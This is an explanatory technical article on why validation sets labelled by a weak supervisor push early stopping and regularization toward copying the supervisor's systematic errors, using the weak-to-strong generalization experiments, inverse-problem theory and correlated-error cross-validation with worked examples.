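# Setting early stopping and regularization when the only validation labels are flawed

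## What has to be chosen, and why is there no clean data to choose it with?

Early stopping and regularization both limit how closely a machine-learning model fits its training data. Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete, and regularization adds a penalty or constraint during training. Each has a setting that someone has to choose, such as the number of training steps or the size of the penalty. The standard method is to try several values and compare the resulting models on a validation set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. The comparison depends on the validation labels being right. When a strong model learns from a weaker source, its validation labels usually come from that same source, and better ones may not be available.

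### A strong student and a weak supervisor

Fine-tuning is further training for a model that has already learned general skills from a large body of text or images. The developer supplies inputs with labels (the answers the model should give), and training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs come close to those labels. The labels normally come from a source that knows the task better than the model does. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies the reverse case, where the model being trained, called the student, is more capable than the supervisor that labels its data.

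Burns and colleagues' motivating example is an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers cannot reliably tell whether such code is safe to run or does what the user meant. Their verdicts can still serve as training labels, but Burns and colleagues expect that no clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct, will exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" studied the problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor, on tasks with known answers. The researchers split each dataset in half and fine-tuned the small model on the first half with correct labels. Its predictions on the second half became the weak labels, and a large model fine-tuned on them was the student. A second copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, served as the performance ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and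 the tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

Let f be the true target, g the supervisor, e = g − f the supervisor's error, and s_t the student after training time t. Training pulls s_t towards g, but the developer wants f. The developer hopes that a pretrained student already represents f well enough for imperfect labels to bring it out, but a capable student can also learn e.

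The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image experiment the supervisor, an old classifier called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of test images. A student built on a stronger vision model scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over its supervisor, a PGR of 41.5%. A PGR of 100% means that the student did as well with weak labels as with correct ones, and 0% means that it did no better than its supervisor. PGR can mislead because it is relative. A smaller student with the same supervisor reached only 60.7% accuracy but had a PGR of 57.8%, because it scored just 63.7% even when trained on correct labels.

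All three numbers in the formula require clean labels, so a developer who has only weak labels cannot compute PGR or use it to choose a model. PGR is a way to grade a finished experiment. Burns and colleagues did check true performance many times while developing their methods, and held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard. Checking true performance is reasonable in research, but it is possible only when clean labels are available.

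### The settings, and the usual way to pick them

The most basic setting is training length, which developers count in steps (weight updates, each on a small batch of examples) or epochs (passes through the data). Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs on the language tasks, five on chess and one on chatbot preferences.

Other settings restrict the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each step. Its counterpart in linear regression is the ridge penalty, which adds α times the squared size of the weights to the loss, where the developer chooses α. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns only a simple correction to each layer. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be.

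The student's training target can also be changed. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced replaces each weak label with a weighted average of that label, with weight 1 − w, and the student's own current prediction rounded to yes or no, with weight w. At w = 0 the student only imitates the supervisor. They raised w from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. These values also have to be chosen, and a bad choice of w could reinforce the student's own mistakes instead of the supervisor's.

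In ordinary early stopping, the developer sets aside a validation set, measures the model's accuracy on it at regular intervals during training, and saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, each time. Validation accuracy fluctuates, so a single dip is a poor reason to stop. The developer instead sets a patience, the number of consecutive measurements without a new best after which training stops. With a patience of 3 and accuracies of 70, 73, 74, 73.5, 73.8 and 73.2%, training ends after the sixth measurement, and the developer keeps the third checkpoint.

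This procedure doesn't check the labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on held-out weak labels, and a later section covers what they lost by doing so. Ideally, one would choose the checkpoint with the lowest clean risk, which is the expected error measured against f. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, call the corresponding stopping time an oracle quantity because it describes the training run, but finding it in practice requires validation data. With a weak supervisor, that data would have to be clean.

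### Random and systematic error

Labelling errors can be random or systematic. An annotator who knows the right answers but presses the wrong key one time in ten makes random errors. These follow no pattern, and if the annotator labelled the same example again, the second label would probably be right. A supervisor that accepts every long answer as correct makes systematic errors. Asking it again gives the same label because the mistake is a repeatable function of the input, and a model can learn that function as it learns anything else.

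Accuracy does not distinguish random errors from errors that depend on the input. Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors by taking correct labels and flipping enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model. They flipped labels at random for one supervisor and on the examples with the longest prompts for another, so the two are wrong equally often but on different examples. Real weak models probably make both kinds of error, but much of their error depends on the input because it comes from what a small model fails to understand.

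### Stopping time and penalty as filters

We can calculate exactly how much of the training labels a model has fitted at each moment if the model is linear in its weights and is trained on squared loss, starting from zero, with infinitesimally small steps (an idealization of gradient descent called gradient flow). The labels then split into components, which are fixed patterns across the examples, and the model learns each component at its own rate λ, which is different from the optimizer's step size. λ is large for patterns along which the inputs vary a lot and small for patterns along which they vary little.

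If y is the size of a component in the labels and p its size in the model's predictions, gradient flow obeys dp/dt = λ(y − p) with p = 0 at the start. The solution is

p(t) = (1 − exp(−λt)) · y.

The factor in front of y is the spectral filter, the share of the component that training has let in by time t. Ridge regression has a filter as well, λ/(λ + α). Setting α = 1/t turns it into λt/(1 + λt), which behaves much like the first:

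| λt | Share let in by gradient flow | Share let in by ridge, α = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

Stopping early and penalizing heavily have roughly the same effect, since both keep strong components and shrink faint ones. Both act on the labels as given. In a weakly labelled dataset, each component is a sum of some f and some e, and each method multiplies both parts by the same factor.

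Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge at α = 1/t, for every t. Risk here is the expected squared error of the estimated weights. The proof compares the two methods component by component. The share of the true signal still missing is exp(−λt) for gradient flow, which is never more than the 1/(1 + λt) for ridge. The share of noise let in is at most 1.2985 times as large for gradient flow as for ridge, and squaring that gives 1.69. When each method has its best setting and the true signal favours no direction on average, the ratio of gradient flow's risk to ridge's is between 1 and 1.22. *Accelerated Gradient Flow* (2022) lowered the upper bound to 1.08.

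The equivalence has limits, and several of them matter for fine-tuning.

- No formula for α in terms of t makes the two filters equal for every λ. Under the assumption of a signal with no preferred direction, Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, showed that even optimally stopped gradient descent falls short of optimally tuned ridge, except in degenerate cases.
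- On other problems ridge is much the worse of the two. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that stopped gradient descent always stays within a constant factor of ridge, while the risk of ridge can be larger by a power of the sample size, even at its best penalty. The last row of the table hints at why: ridge still holds back 9% of a component that gradient flow has fitted almost completely.
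- The 1.69 bound assumes label noise that averages to zero, and systematic error does not. Suppose that in the only component that matters the supervisor's error equals the true value, so that the label is twice too large, and take λt = 1. Ridge halves the label and lands exactly on the truth. Gradient flow keeps 63% of it and overshoots by 26%. No constant factor can cover that case.
- Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, not from zero. Stopping early keeps the model near its starting point, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls it towards zero. A comparable penalty would have to measure distance from the pretrained weights.
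- Language models seldom train on squared loss. Wu and colleagues cite a result for all smooth convex losses, but it is far looser: the weights along the two paths can differ in length by a factor of up to about 3.4 and in direction by up to 45 degrees. For logistic regression, a closer relative of classifier training, *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) observes that analyses more commonly concern the limit of endless training, which is little help in deciding where to stop.

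The filters also apply beyond linear regression. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová use them for kernel methods, which also describe very wide neural networks whose internal features stay fixed during training. In real fine-tuning the features can change, so for a large language model the filter is best treated as a guide to what happens, not a formula.

### Inverse problems

Decades before weak-to-strong training, researchers working on inverse problems had to choose the same kind of setting without clean data. An inverse problem is the task of recovering a cause from noisy measurements of its effects. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Clason, 2021) gives medical imaging and non-destructive testing as typical applications. In medical imaging, the scanner records signals outside the body, and the doctor wants to know what is inside.

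A tiny error in the measurements can cause a huge error in the answer. Clason's example is finding the slope of a measured curve. Suppose the measurement error is a fast ripple, δ·sin(kx/δ), with δ = 0.001 and k = 5. The measured curve is never off by more than 0.001, but its slope is off by as much as 5. More generally, if the measurement process damps one component of the cause to a thousandth of its size, undoing the damping magnifies the measurement error in that component a thousandfold.

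In an inverse problem, a solution that fits the measurements perfectly also fits the noise and magnifies it. Regularization limits this but introduces an error of its own. As regularization weakens, the error from noise grows and the error from regularization shrinks, so the best setting is somewhere in between, just as there is a best time to stop training. Ali and colleagues trace early-stopped gradient descent back to work on inverse problems from 1974, some fifteen years before its use on neural networks.

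De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues (2005), in *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem*, made the connection precise for regularized least squares. The function to be learned corresponds to the unknown cause, and the training labels are the noisy measurements. They also point out two differences. A learner needs only accurate predictions, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the cause, and part of the "noise" in learning comes from having finitely many examples.

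In their translation, the exact data are the average label at each input. Under weak supervision, a supervisor with systematic error makes that average g instead of f, so to aim at f, one has to count e as noise. The theory allows this, because *Variational Regularization in Inverse Problems and Machine Learning* (2021) defines the noise level, δ, as a measure of both deterministic and random errors in the data.

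Validation in the machine-learning sense is rarely available here. The doctor cannot look up the true image, and measurements held back for checking come from the same scanner. Good agreement with them would be weak evidence anyway, because in the slope example the fit to the curve is excellent and the slope is still useless. So the field developed rules that choose the amount of regularization from other information. Clason sorts them by whether they use the noise level alone, the noise level and the noisy data, or the noisy data alone. The discrepancy principle and Lepskii's balancing principle both use the noise level and the data. None of these rules requires a clean example, but most require the noise level δ. For a weak supervisor, δ is the size of e, which somebody also has to estimate without clean labels.

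## Why does a validation set labelled by the same supervisor favour training too long?

A developer with no clean labels and no estimate of δ can still use ordinary early stopping with a weak validation set, meaning held-out examples labelled by the same supervisor as the training data. The developer can use this set to detect a student that memorizes individual training examples, but not one that copies the supervisor's systematic errors.

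### Weak validation loss and clean risk

The student's distance from the supervisor's label is s_t − g. Since g = f + e, this equals (s_t − f) − e. Squaring it and averaging over inputs gives

E[(s_t − g)²] = E[(s_t − f)²] + E[e²] − 2E[(s_t − f)e].

The left side is the weak validation loss, which the developer can measure. On the right, E[(s_t − f)²] is the clean risk, which the developer wants to minimize. E[e²] is the supervisor's mean squared error. It doesn't depend on training time, so it raises the whole validation curve equally and doesn't change when the minimum occurs. We can call the remaining expectation, E[(s_t − f)e], the overlap. It is large when the student and supervisor err in the same direction on the same inputs. Because the identity subtracts the overlap, shared mistakes lower the validation loss.

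A student that has learned the truth exactly has zero clean risk and zero overlap, so its weak validation loss is E[e²]. A student that copies the supervisor exactly has a clean risk of E[e²], but its overlap is also E[e²], so its weak validation loss is zero. A developer who chooses between them by weak validation loss will therefore keep the copy.

Random label errors do not cause this problem. Suppose each validation label is the true value plus an independently drawn error that averages zero at every input. The student trained on other examples, so its error at a validation input is unrelated to the label's error, and the overlap between the two averages zero. The weak validation loss is then the clean risk plus a constant, so it is lowest at the oracle stopping time.

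It matters as much that the errors average zero as that they are drawn afresh. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) describe someone who adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to every target in both the training and the validation set. If the additions average 0.5, the student learns to predict 0.5 too high, and the validation labels are also 0.5 too high on average. Toner and Storkey argue that early stopping is unlikely to correct this. (Their subject is classification, where accuracy on noisy labels can remain a sound guide if the noise is class-preserving, meaning that the most likely noisy label at every input is still the correct one.) In general, we can split a supervisor's error into a systematic part, which is its average at each input, and a random remainder, and only the systematic part contributes to the overlap.

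The overlap shrinks during training if the supervisor's error partly cancels the truth, for example by halving every value. The student then approaches the truth from below and never passes it, so longer training is the right choice. The validation set favours training too long when the supervisor's errors take the student away from the truth as it learns them.

### Accuracy and cross-entropy

Developers often track accuracy instead of squared loss. For yes-or-no labels the same identity holds, because the student and the supervisor disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong:

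P(disagree) = P(student wrong) + P(supervisor wrong) − 2P(both wrong).

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 30% of examples. An early checkpoint is wrong on 20%, and the supervisor is also wrong on half of those. The two disagree on 20 + 30 − 20 = 30% of examples, so the checkpoint's accuracy on weak labels is 70%. A later checkpoint is wrong on 25% of examples, including 22% where the supervisor is also wrong. Disagreement falls to 25 + 30 − 44 = 11%, so accuracy on weak labels rises to 89%. The developer sees validation accuracy rise by 19 points, while true accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

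Real students appear to share many of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. On a yes-or-no task, the formula above allows this only if the supervisor is also wrong on more than half of the student's mistakes. If the errors were independent, a supervisor with a 30% error rate would be wrong on only 30% of the student's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, which suggests that a pretrained model doesn't pick up every systematic error easily.

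For cross-entropy, the usual loss in training language models, the algebra is slightly different. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, work with a broad class of losses in which the label enters through a product with some function of the prediction. In cross-entropy that function is the log-odds of the predicted probability. If s_t is the student's probability of "yes", replacing f by g as the label gives

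weak cross-entropy = clean cross-entropy − E[e · ln(s_t/(1 − s_t))].

For example, if the right answer is no (0) and the supervisor's label is yes (1), then e = 1. A student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a clean loss of 2.30 and a weak loss of 0.11. The weak loss understates the clean loss by ln 9, or about 2.20, and this gap grows as the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

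### Why holding out inputs does not help

Holding out examples works when label errors are independent of each other. If a student memorizes a typing error in a training label, that doesn't improve its score on held-out examples, because the typing errors there are unrelated. But a supervisor with systematic error makes the same kinds of mistakes on held-out inputs as on training inputs.

In *Avoiding Your Teacher's Mistakes* (2017), Dehghani, Severyn and colleagues trained networks on labels from two supervisors of this sort. One was BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document matches a search query. The other labelled the sentiment of a sentence by averaging the scores that a lexicon assigns to its words. An average ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" always receive the same label. A network that reproduced the averaging rule would score perfectly on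 held-out sentences with lexicon labels, however many there were. To address this, they added a second network that estimated how far to trust each weak label, and they had to train it on a small set of human labels.

A bigger validation set doesn't help either, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the distance to g. More training data can even make things worse. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In their experiments, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Memorizing examples cannot explain that fall, because the student had seen each example at most once.

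With finite data, the weak validation loss usually starts to rise eventually because of ordinary overfitting, as the student fits chance patterns in the training sample. But the clean risk may have been rising for a long time by then.

### A worked example with two components

The spectral filter lets us track both losses exactly. Suppose the labels have two components and the dataset is large enough that we can ignore sampling noise. The first component is all signal, with size 1 and rate λ = 1. The second is all supervisor error, with size 0.5 and rate λ = 0.1. The true values are therefore (1, 0) and the supervisor's labels are (1, 0.5).

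At time t the student's values are 1 − exp(−t) and 0.5(1 − exp(−0.1t)). Measured against the truth, its squared error is

clean risk = exp(−2t) + 0.25(1 − exp(−0.1t))².

Measured against the labels, it is

weak validation loss = exp(−2t) + 0.25 exp(−0.2t).

The clean risk and the weak validation loss both contain exp(−2t), the signal still to be learned. The other term in the clean risk is the supervisor's error learned so far, which grows during training, while the other term in the weak validation loss is the error not yet learned, which shrinks. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the loss on validation labels whose errors are fresh and random, with the same mean square of 0.25.

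| t | Clean risk | Weak validation loss | Loss with fresh random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.340 | 0.388 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.186 | 0.277 |
| 2.7 | 0.0185 | 0.150 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.092 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.350 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.437 |
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.00001 | 0.497 |
| no limit | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |

Clean risk is lowest at t = 2.7, when the student has learned 93% of the signal and 24% of the error. It then climbs to 0.25, which is the supervisor's error and more than thirteen times the minimum. The weak validation loss, however, never stops falling, because it rewards the student for copying the supervisor's errors. Between t = 2.7 and t = 10, clean risk rises by 0.081, but twice the overlap between the student's errors and the supervisor's rises by 0.198. The validation loss is reduced by that second amount, so it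 falls by 0.117 overall.

No patience setting would end this run, because the weak validation loss reaches a new low at every measurement. A developer might instead stop once that loss falls by less than 0.001 per unit of time. That happens at about t = 19, where the clean risk is 0.18, almost ten times its lowest value in the run. The weak validation loss is also a poor guide to the ridge penalty, since it is lowest with no penalty, while the clean risk reaches its minimum of 0.055 near α = 0.18.

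The example also shows that the validation curve alone cannot determine when to stop. Suppose instead that the second component is true, so that f is (1, 0.5) and the supervisor makes no errors. The labels and the weak validation loss at every t are unchanged, but the right decision is now to train forever. Stopping at t = 2.7 would leave a clean risk of 0.15 instead of zero.

How much training too long raises the clean risk depends on the rates at which the student learns the signal and the error. If both rates are 1, the clean risk is exp(−2t) + 0.25(1 − exp(−t))². Its minimum is 0.20, at t = 1.61, compared with 0.25 if training never stops. At the minimum, the student has learned 80% of the signal and 80% of the error. The two stay in the same proportion throughout, so no stopping time helps much, and the small gain comes from shrinking the whole label. The weak validation loss is now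 1.25 exp(−2t), which still falls forever, but following it leaves the clean risk only 0.05 above its minimum.

### The same failure in statistics

Statisticians ran into this problem when fitting smooth curves to noisy measurements. A kernel smoother estimates the curve at each point by averaging nearby measurements. Its bandwidth sets how near they must be, so a small bandwidth means little regularization. Statisticians usually choose the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each measurement from all the others and averages the squared errors. This works if the measurement errors are independent, but in a time series neighbouring errors are often alike. Opsomer, Wang and Yang (2001), in *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors*, reviewed how such correlation affects kernel methods, splines and wavelets, including how it causes several popular ways of choosing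 the amount of smoothing to fail.

The cause is again the overlap. In *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, De Brabanter, De Brabanter and colleagues (2011) prove that the expected cross-validation score equals the true error plus the noise variance, minus twice the average covariance between the prediction at a point and the measurement error there. They illustrate the effect by adding increasingly correlated errors to 200 evenly spaced points on a smooth curve. The last column shows their corrected method.

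| Correlation of errors | Bandwidth from cross-validation | Bandwidth from corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

The points are 0.005 apart, so a bandwidth of 0.0072 is less than one and a half times the gap between neighbours, and the fitted curve follows the noise. Positively correlated errors require more smoothing than independent ones, so cross-validation moves the bandwidth in the wrong direction.

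Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, proved that with enough data, a correlation of only 0.25 between adjacent errors can lead cross-validation to choose a curve that passes almost exactly through the measurements. Hart explains that cross-validation selects for good predictions of the measurements, and when errors are correlated, the neighbours' errors help to predict a measurement even though they are no guide to the true curve. Under weak supervision, the neighbours are the inputs on which the supervisor makes the same mistake. For example, the student can use training labels on some long answers to predict the supervisor's errors on others.

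### What the corrections require

The overlap is the only thing wrong with the validation loss, so estimating it would correct the choice of when to stop training. Several methods can estimate it, but each needs information about the supervisor's errors that a developer with one weak supervisor doesn't have.

Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) show in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that cross-validation stays unbiased on correlated data if the held-out examples are related to the training examples in the same way as the future cases are. For example, a shop may want to predict how much customers will spend, when each customer tends to spend more or less than average. Ordinary cross-validation works for predicting new purchases by the same customers, but it is too optimistic for new customers, because the model has partly learned the old customers' tendencies and the held-out purchases reflect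 those same tendencies.

A weak validation set gives an unbiased estimate of how well a model predicts the supervisor's future labels. However, the developer wants the model to predict the target, which does not contain e, the error present in all the labels.

For the second kind of task, Rabinowicz and Rosset add a correction to the cross-validation score:

(2/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where n is the number of examples and hᵢⱼ is the weight of label yⱼ in the prediction for held-out example i. The formula applies to models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, such as ridge regression. It also requires the covariance between the labels of every pair of examples. In a simulation with a true error of 60.0, the corrected score averaged about 60.1, whether they supplied the covariance or estimated it. On real purchases by 100 customers, it identified the best of three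 models for predicting new customers' spending, which ordinary cross-validation did not.

They could estimate the covariance because they had many customers and knew who made each purchase. Comparing customers separates the peculiarities of each from what they all share. With only one supervisor, this comparison is impossible. Every label contains the same e, so nothing in the data separates it from f.

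In the two-component example, adding the right correction, 0.5(1 − exp(−0.1t)), to the weak validation loss gives the clean risk plus 0.25, with the minimum back at t = 2.7. But calculating that correction requires knowing the size of the error and that it lies in the second component. A developer who assumed the same amount of error in the first component would add 0.5(1 − exp(−t)), and the resulting curve would still fall forever.

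Yuval and Rosset extended the method to models whose predictions are not weighted sums of their training labels, such as neural networks, and to losses including cross-entropy and classification error. One version simulates many datasets from an assumed model of the errors and refits the predictive model to each, which they warn can take too much computation in realistic settings. They also give approximations for particular error models that need less computation, and apply them to deep networks. All of these methods need a description of the errors, such as a random shift for each customer or region, and the data to estimate its parameters.

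Another approach does not need the full covariance if the correlation fades quickly with distance. De Brabanter and colleagues first choose a bandwidth using a kernel that gives no weight to measurements right next to the point of interest. They use the result to estimate how far the correlation reaches, then leave out that many neighbours on each side when they cross-validate. This is often reasonable for a time series, but a supervisor that accepts every long answer makes the same mistake on long answers about law and about cooking, so there is no small neighbourhood to leave out. If the developer knew that length was the problem, they could train on short answers only and validate on long ones. The student could not learn the error from its training data, but it would also face answers unlike any it had trained on.

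Generalized cross-validation (GCV) needs no held-out data. It divides the training error by (1 − d/n)², where n is the number of examples and d is the effective number of fitted parameters. For ridge regression, d is the sum of the spectral filters over all components. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, showed that GCV misestimates the true error when examples are correlated, and that earlier corrections also fail. Their replacement, CorrGCV, becomes exact as the numbers of examples and features grow together. It requires the pattern of correlation between examples, which can often be estimated from the inputs, and it assumes that the label noise follows the same pattern. If it doesn't, the training error is no longer proportional to the true error, and no correction of this type can work without the noise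 level.

A weak supervisor breaks a more basic assumption of Atanasov and colleagues' model, that the noise is independent of the inputs, because systematic error is a function of them. Suppose the examples are independent and both f and e are linear in the input. Then g is linear too, and ridge regression on the weak labels is a standard noiseless problem. Ordinary GCV will estimate the distance to g accurately, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the systematic error.

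Hart faced the same obstacle with time series. He wrote that some assumption about the errors is unavoidable, because the data alone cannot determine which part is the curve and which part is error. He could assume that the true curve varies slowly and the errors quickly, and so estimate the correlation from differences between successive measurements. A weak supervisor's errors, however, may vary as slowly as the truth. Hart also notes that the covariance is easy to estimate from several independent copies of the data, which suggests having several supervisors label the same examples. Their disagreements would reveal the errors peculiar to each. But small models are likely to make many of the same errors, and an error common to all the supervisors would still be indistinguishable from the truth.

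## How much does stopping on weak labels cost in weak-to-strong fine-tuning?

The two-component example shows how a weak validation set can lead a developer to train too long, but its numbers are invented. Burns and colleagues measured the effect on real models in 2023. They compared three ways to pick a checkpoint from a training run: the last one, the one with the highest accuracy on held-out weak labels, and the one with the highest accuracy on clean test labels. They call the clean-label choice cheating, because a developer with only a weak supervisor has no clean labels to use. That choice approximates the oracle stopping time, so the accuracy lost by validating on weak labels is the gap between it and the weak-label choice.

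### The 2023 measurements

On the language tasks, choosing the checkpoint by clean labels raised the median PGR by about 10 points over choosing it by weak labels, and by about 15 points over keeping the last checkpoint. Stopping on weak labels therefore gave only about a third of the gain possible from early stopping. This gain probably came from limiting ordinary memorization, which becomes possible once the student sees each example a second time and which held-out weak labels can detect.

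How much accuracy a point of PGR represents depends on the task. If the supervisor is right on 60% of examples and the ceiling model on 90%, then 10 points of PGR equal 3 percentage points of accuracy. The loss from stopping on weak labels also depends on the models. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, stopping on clean labels beat stopping on weak labels by about 15 points of PGR instead of 10. Each point also represents more accuracy in that case, because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is wider.

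On the chatbot-preference task, known as reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained for one epoch without early stopping. Choosing the checkpoint by clean labels instead of using the last one raised PGR by about 5 points, a large gain on a task where PGR was usually only about 10%. They did not report results for stopping on weak labels, so how much it would lose is unknown. If accuracy on weak labels rises until the end of the epoch, as the argument about shared errors suggests, stopping on weak labels would select the last checkpoint and lose the full 5 points.

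In the same paper, reward modelling reaches a PGR of 30–40% when the student first learns to continue the chatbot conversations, without preference labels, and then trains on the weak labels. But that figure also includes the gain from stopping on clean labels, so a developer without clean labels should expect a lower PGR.

Burns and colleagues warn that their best-checkpoint figures may be slightly too high, because each accuracy measurement is noisy and the highest of many is usually an overestimate. If twenty checkpoints were equally good and each measurement had an independent error of typically 0.5 percentage points, the highest would overstate the accuracy by about 0.9 points on average, or 3 points of PGR with the 30-point gap above. The real bias is probably smaller, because all the checkpoints of a run are tested on the same questions and their errors tend to be similar. This bias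 could explain part of the 5-point gain on reward modelling, but is less likely to explain gains of 10 or 15 points.

### Over-fitting within a single epoch

True accuracy fell before the student had seen any example twice when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. When the two were close in strength, it typically rose throughout training.

The gap between supervisor and student probably matters because a much weaker supervisor makes more mistakes, and a much stronger student could have answered many of those questions correctly. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer of a given supervisor's mistakes, because they also have more correct answers to lose by copying.

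The kind of error in the labels affects when to stop. Students trained by an artificial supervisor that made random errors often kept improving throughout training. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first and then learned its errors. They overfitted much faster than this when trained by a second artificial supervisor, which was as accurate as the first but wrong on the longest prompts. A good stopping time for one supervisor may therefore be far too late for another with the same accuracy.

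A simpler experiment separates random error from systematic error more cleanly. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers to judge answers to science questions, using a fixed set of internal features from a mid-sized model. The supervisors could use only some of the features and the students could use all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. These students barely improved on their supervisors. Students trained on labels with the same accuracy but random errors became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The students averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

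In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's prediction to every prompt, so the student could copy it. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2%. They consider this relevant to future systems because a model trained on large amounts of human text may easily predict human mistakes, whereas their own students had not been specially trained to predict smaller models.

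However, stopping on weak labels doesn't necessarily do more harm when the student can imitate the errors more easily. In the two-component example, when the student learned the errors as quickly as the truth, no checkpoint was good, so the stopping time hardly mattered.

### Penalties and other standard regularizers

Burns and colleagues took the gain from stopping on clean labels as a sign that better regularization might help, but the standard methods they tried did not. Stronger weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) brought no significant improvement, and neither did LoRA at any rank they tried. Averaging the weights over the course of training and using a loss function designed for noisy labels did not help either. They call these experiments preliminary and say they did not tune each method optimally.

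These results are surprising because early stopping closely resembles a ridge penalty in linear models. If stopping at the right time gains 15 points, a penalty of the right size should gain something too. One explanation is that ordinary weight decay, unlike early stopping, doesn't keep the weights near their pretrained values. LoRA does start from the pretrained weights, but it limits the form of the change, not its size. Another explanation, suggested by Burns and colleagues, is that their students were bad at imitating weak labels anyway, so regularization had less imitation to prevent. They expect regularization to matter more when the student can fit the labels well.

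### The confidence loss

The method that did help on the language tasks was the confidence loss, which mixes the weak label with the student's own answer. Let s be the student's current probability of "yes", g the supervisor's probability, and ŝ the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

L = (1 − w) · CE(s, g) + w · CE(s, ŝ).

This has the same effect as training on the weighted average (1 − w)g + wŝ, where g is the weak label and ŝ is the student's own answer. Because w starts at zero, the student first learns the task from the weak labels alone. When w reaches its final value of 0.5 or 0.75, the student's own answers count at least as much as the weak labels.

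For example, suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold for rounding the student's probability is 0.5.

| w | Target while the student answers "yes" | What happens to the student's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | It changes to "no" |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | It changes to "no", and the target then falls to 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | It stays "yes", with less confidence |
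| 0.75 | 0.775 | It stays "yes", almost unchanged |

In this case the student keeps its answer if w is above about 0.44, assuming that training moves its prediction all the way to the target. Weight decay restrains every change to the weights, whether it makes the student more or less accurate. The confidence loss instead restrains changes to the answers the student already gives, so it regularizes the student towards its own predictions. If pretraining has made those predictions more accurate than the supervisor's labels, the student keeps correct answers that it would otherwise have lost.

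The table would look the same if the student were wrong and the supervisor right. So the developer has to choose w carefully, and a weak validation set doesn't help much because every disagreement with the supervisor counts as a student error. Burns and colleagues, who could check true performance, tuned their methods' settings on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets.

The method also uses information about what share of the correct answers are "yes". Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set the cutoff to count exactly half of each batch as "yes" instead of rounding at 0.5. This made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions, which would reintroduce some of the supervisor's error.

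The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, but it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, it also cut the advantage of clean stopping over weak stopping from about 15 points to about 5. The validation labels were as flawed as before, but the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes late in training, so choosing a late checkpoint did less harm. Some of the remaining 5 points may again come from picking the highest of several noisy measurements.

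When the prompts contained the supervisor's verdict, the confidence loss had an average PGR of only 4.6%, with an uncertainty of more than twice that. The confidence loss also depends on the student making useful predictions about the task before training on the weak labels overwrites them.

### How later experiments chose their settings

No later experiment appears to have repeated the comparison between stopping on clean labels and stopping on weak ones, so the only direct measurements of how much performance is lost by stopping on weak labels are from 2023, on a single family of models. In later work, clean labels often influence a setting other than the stopping time.

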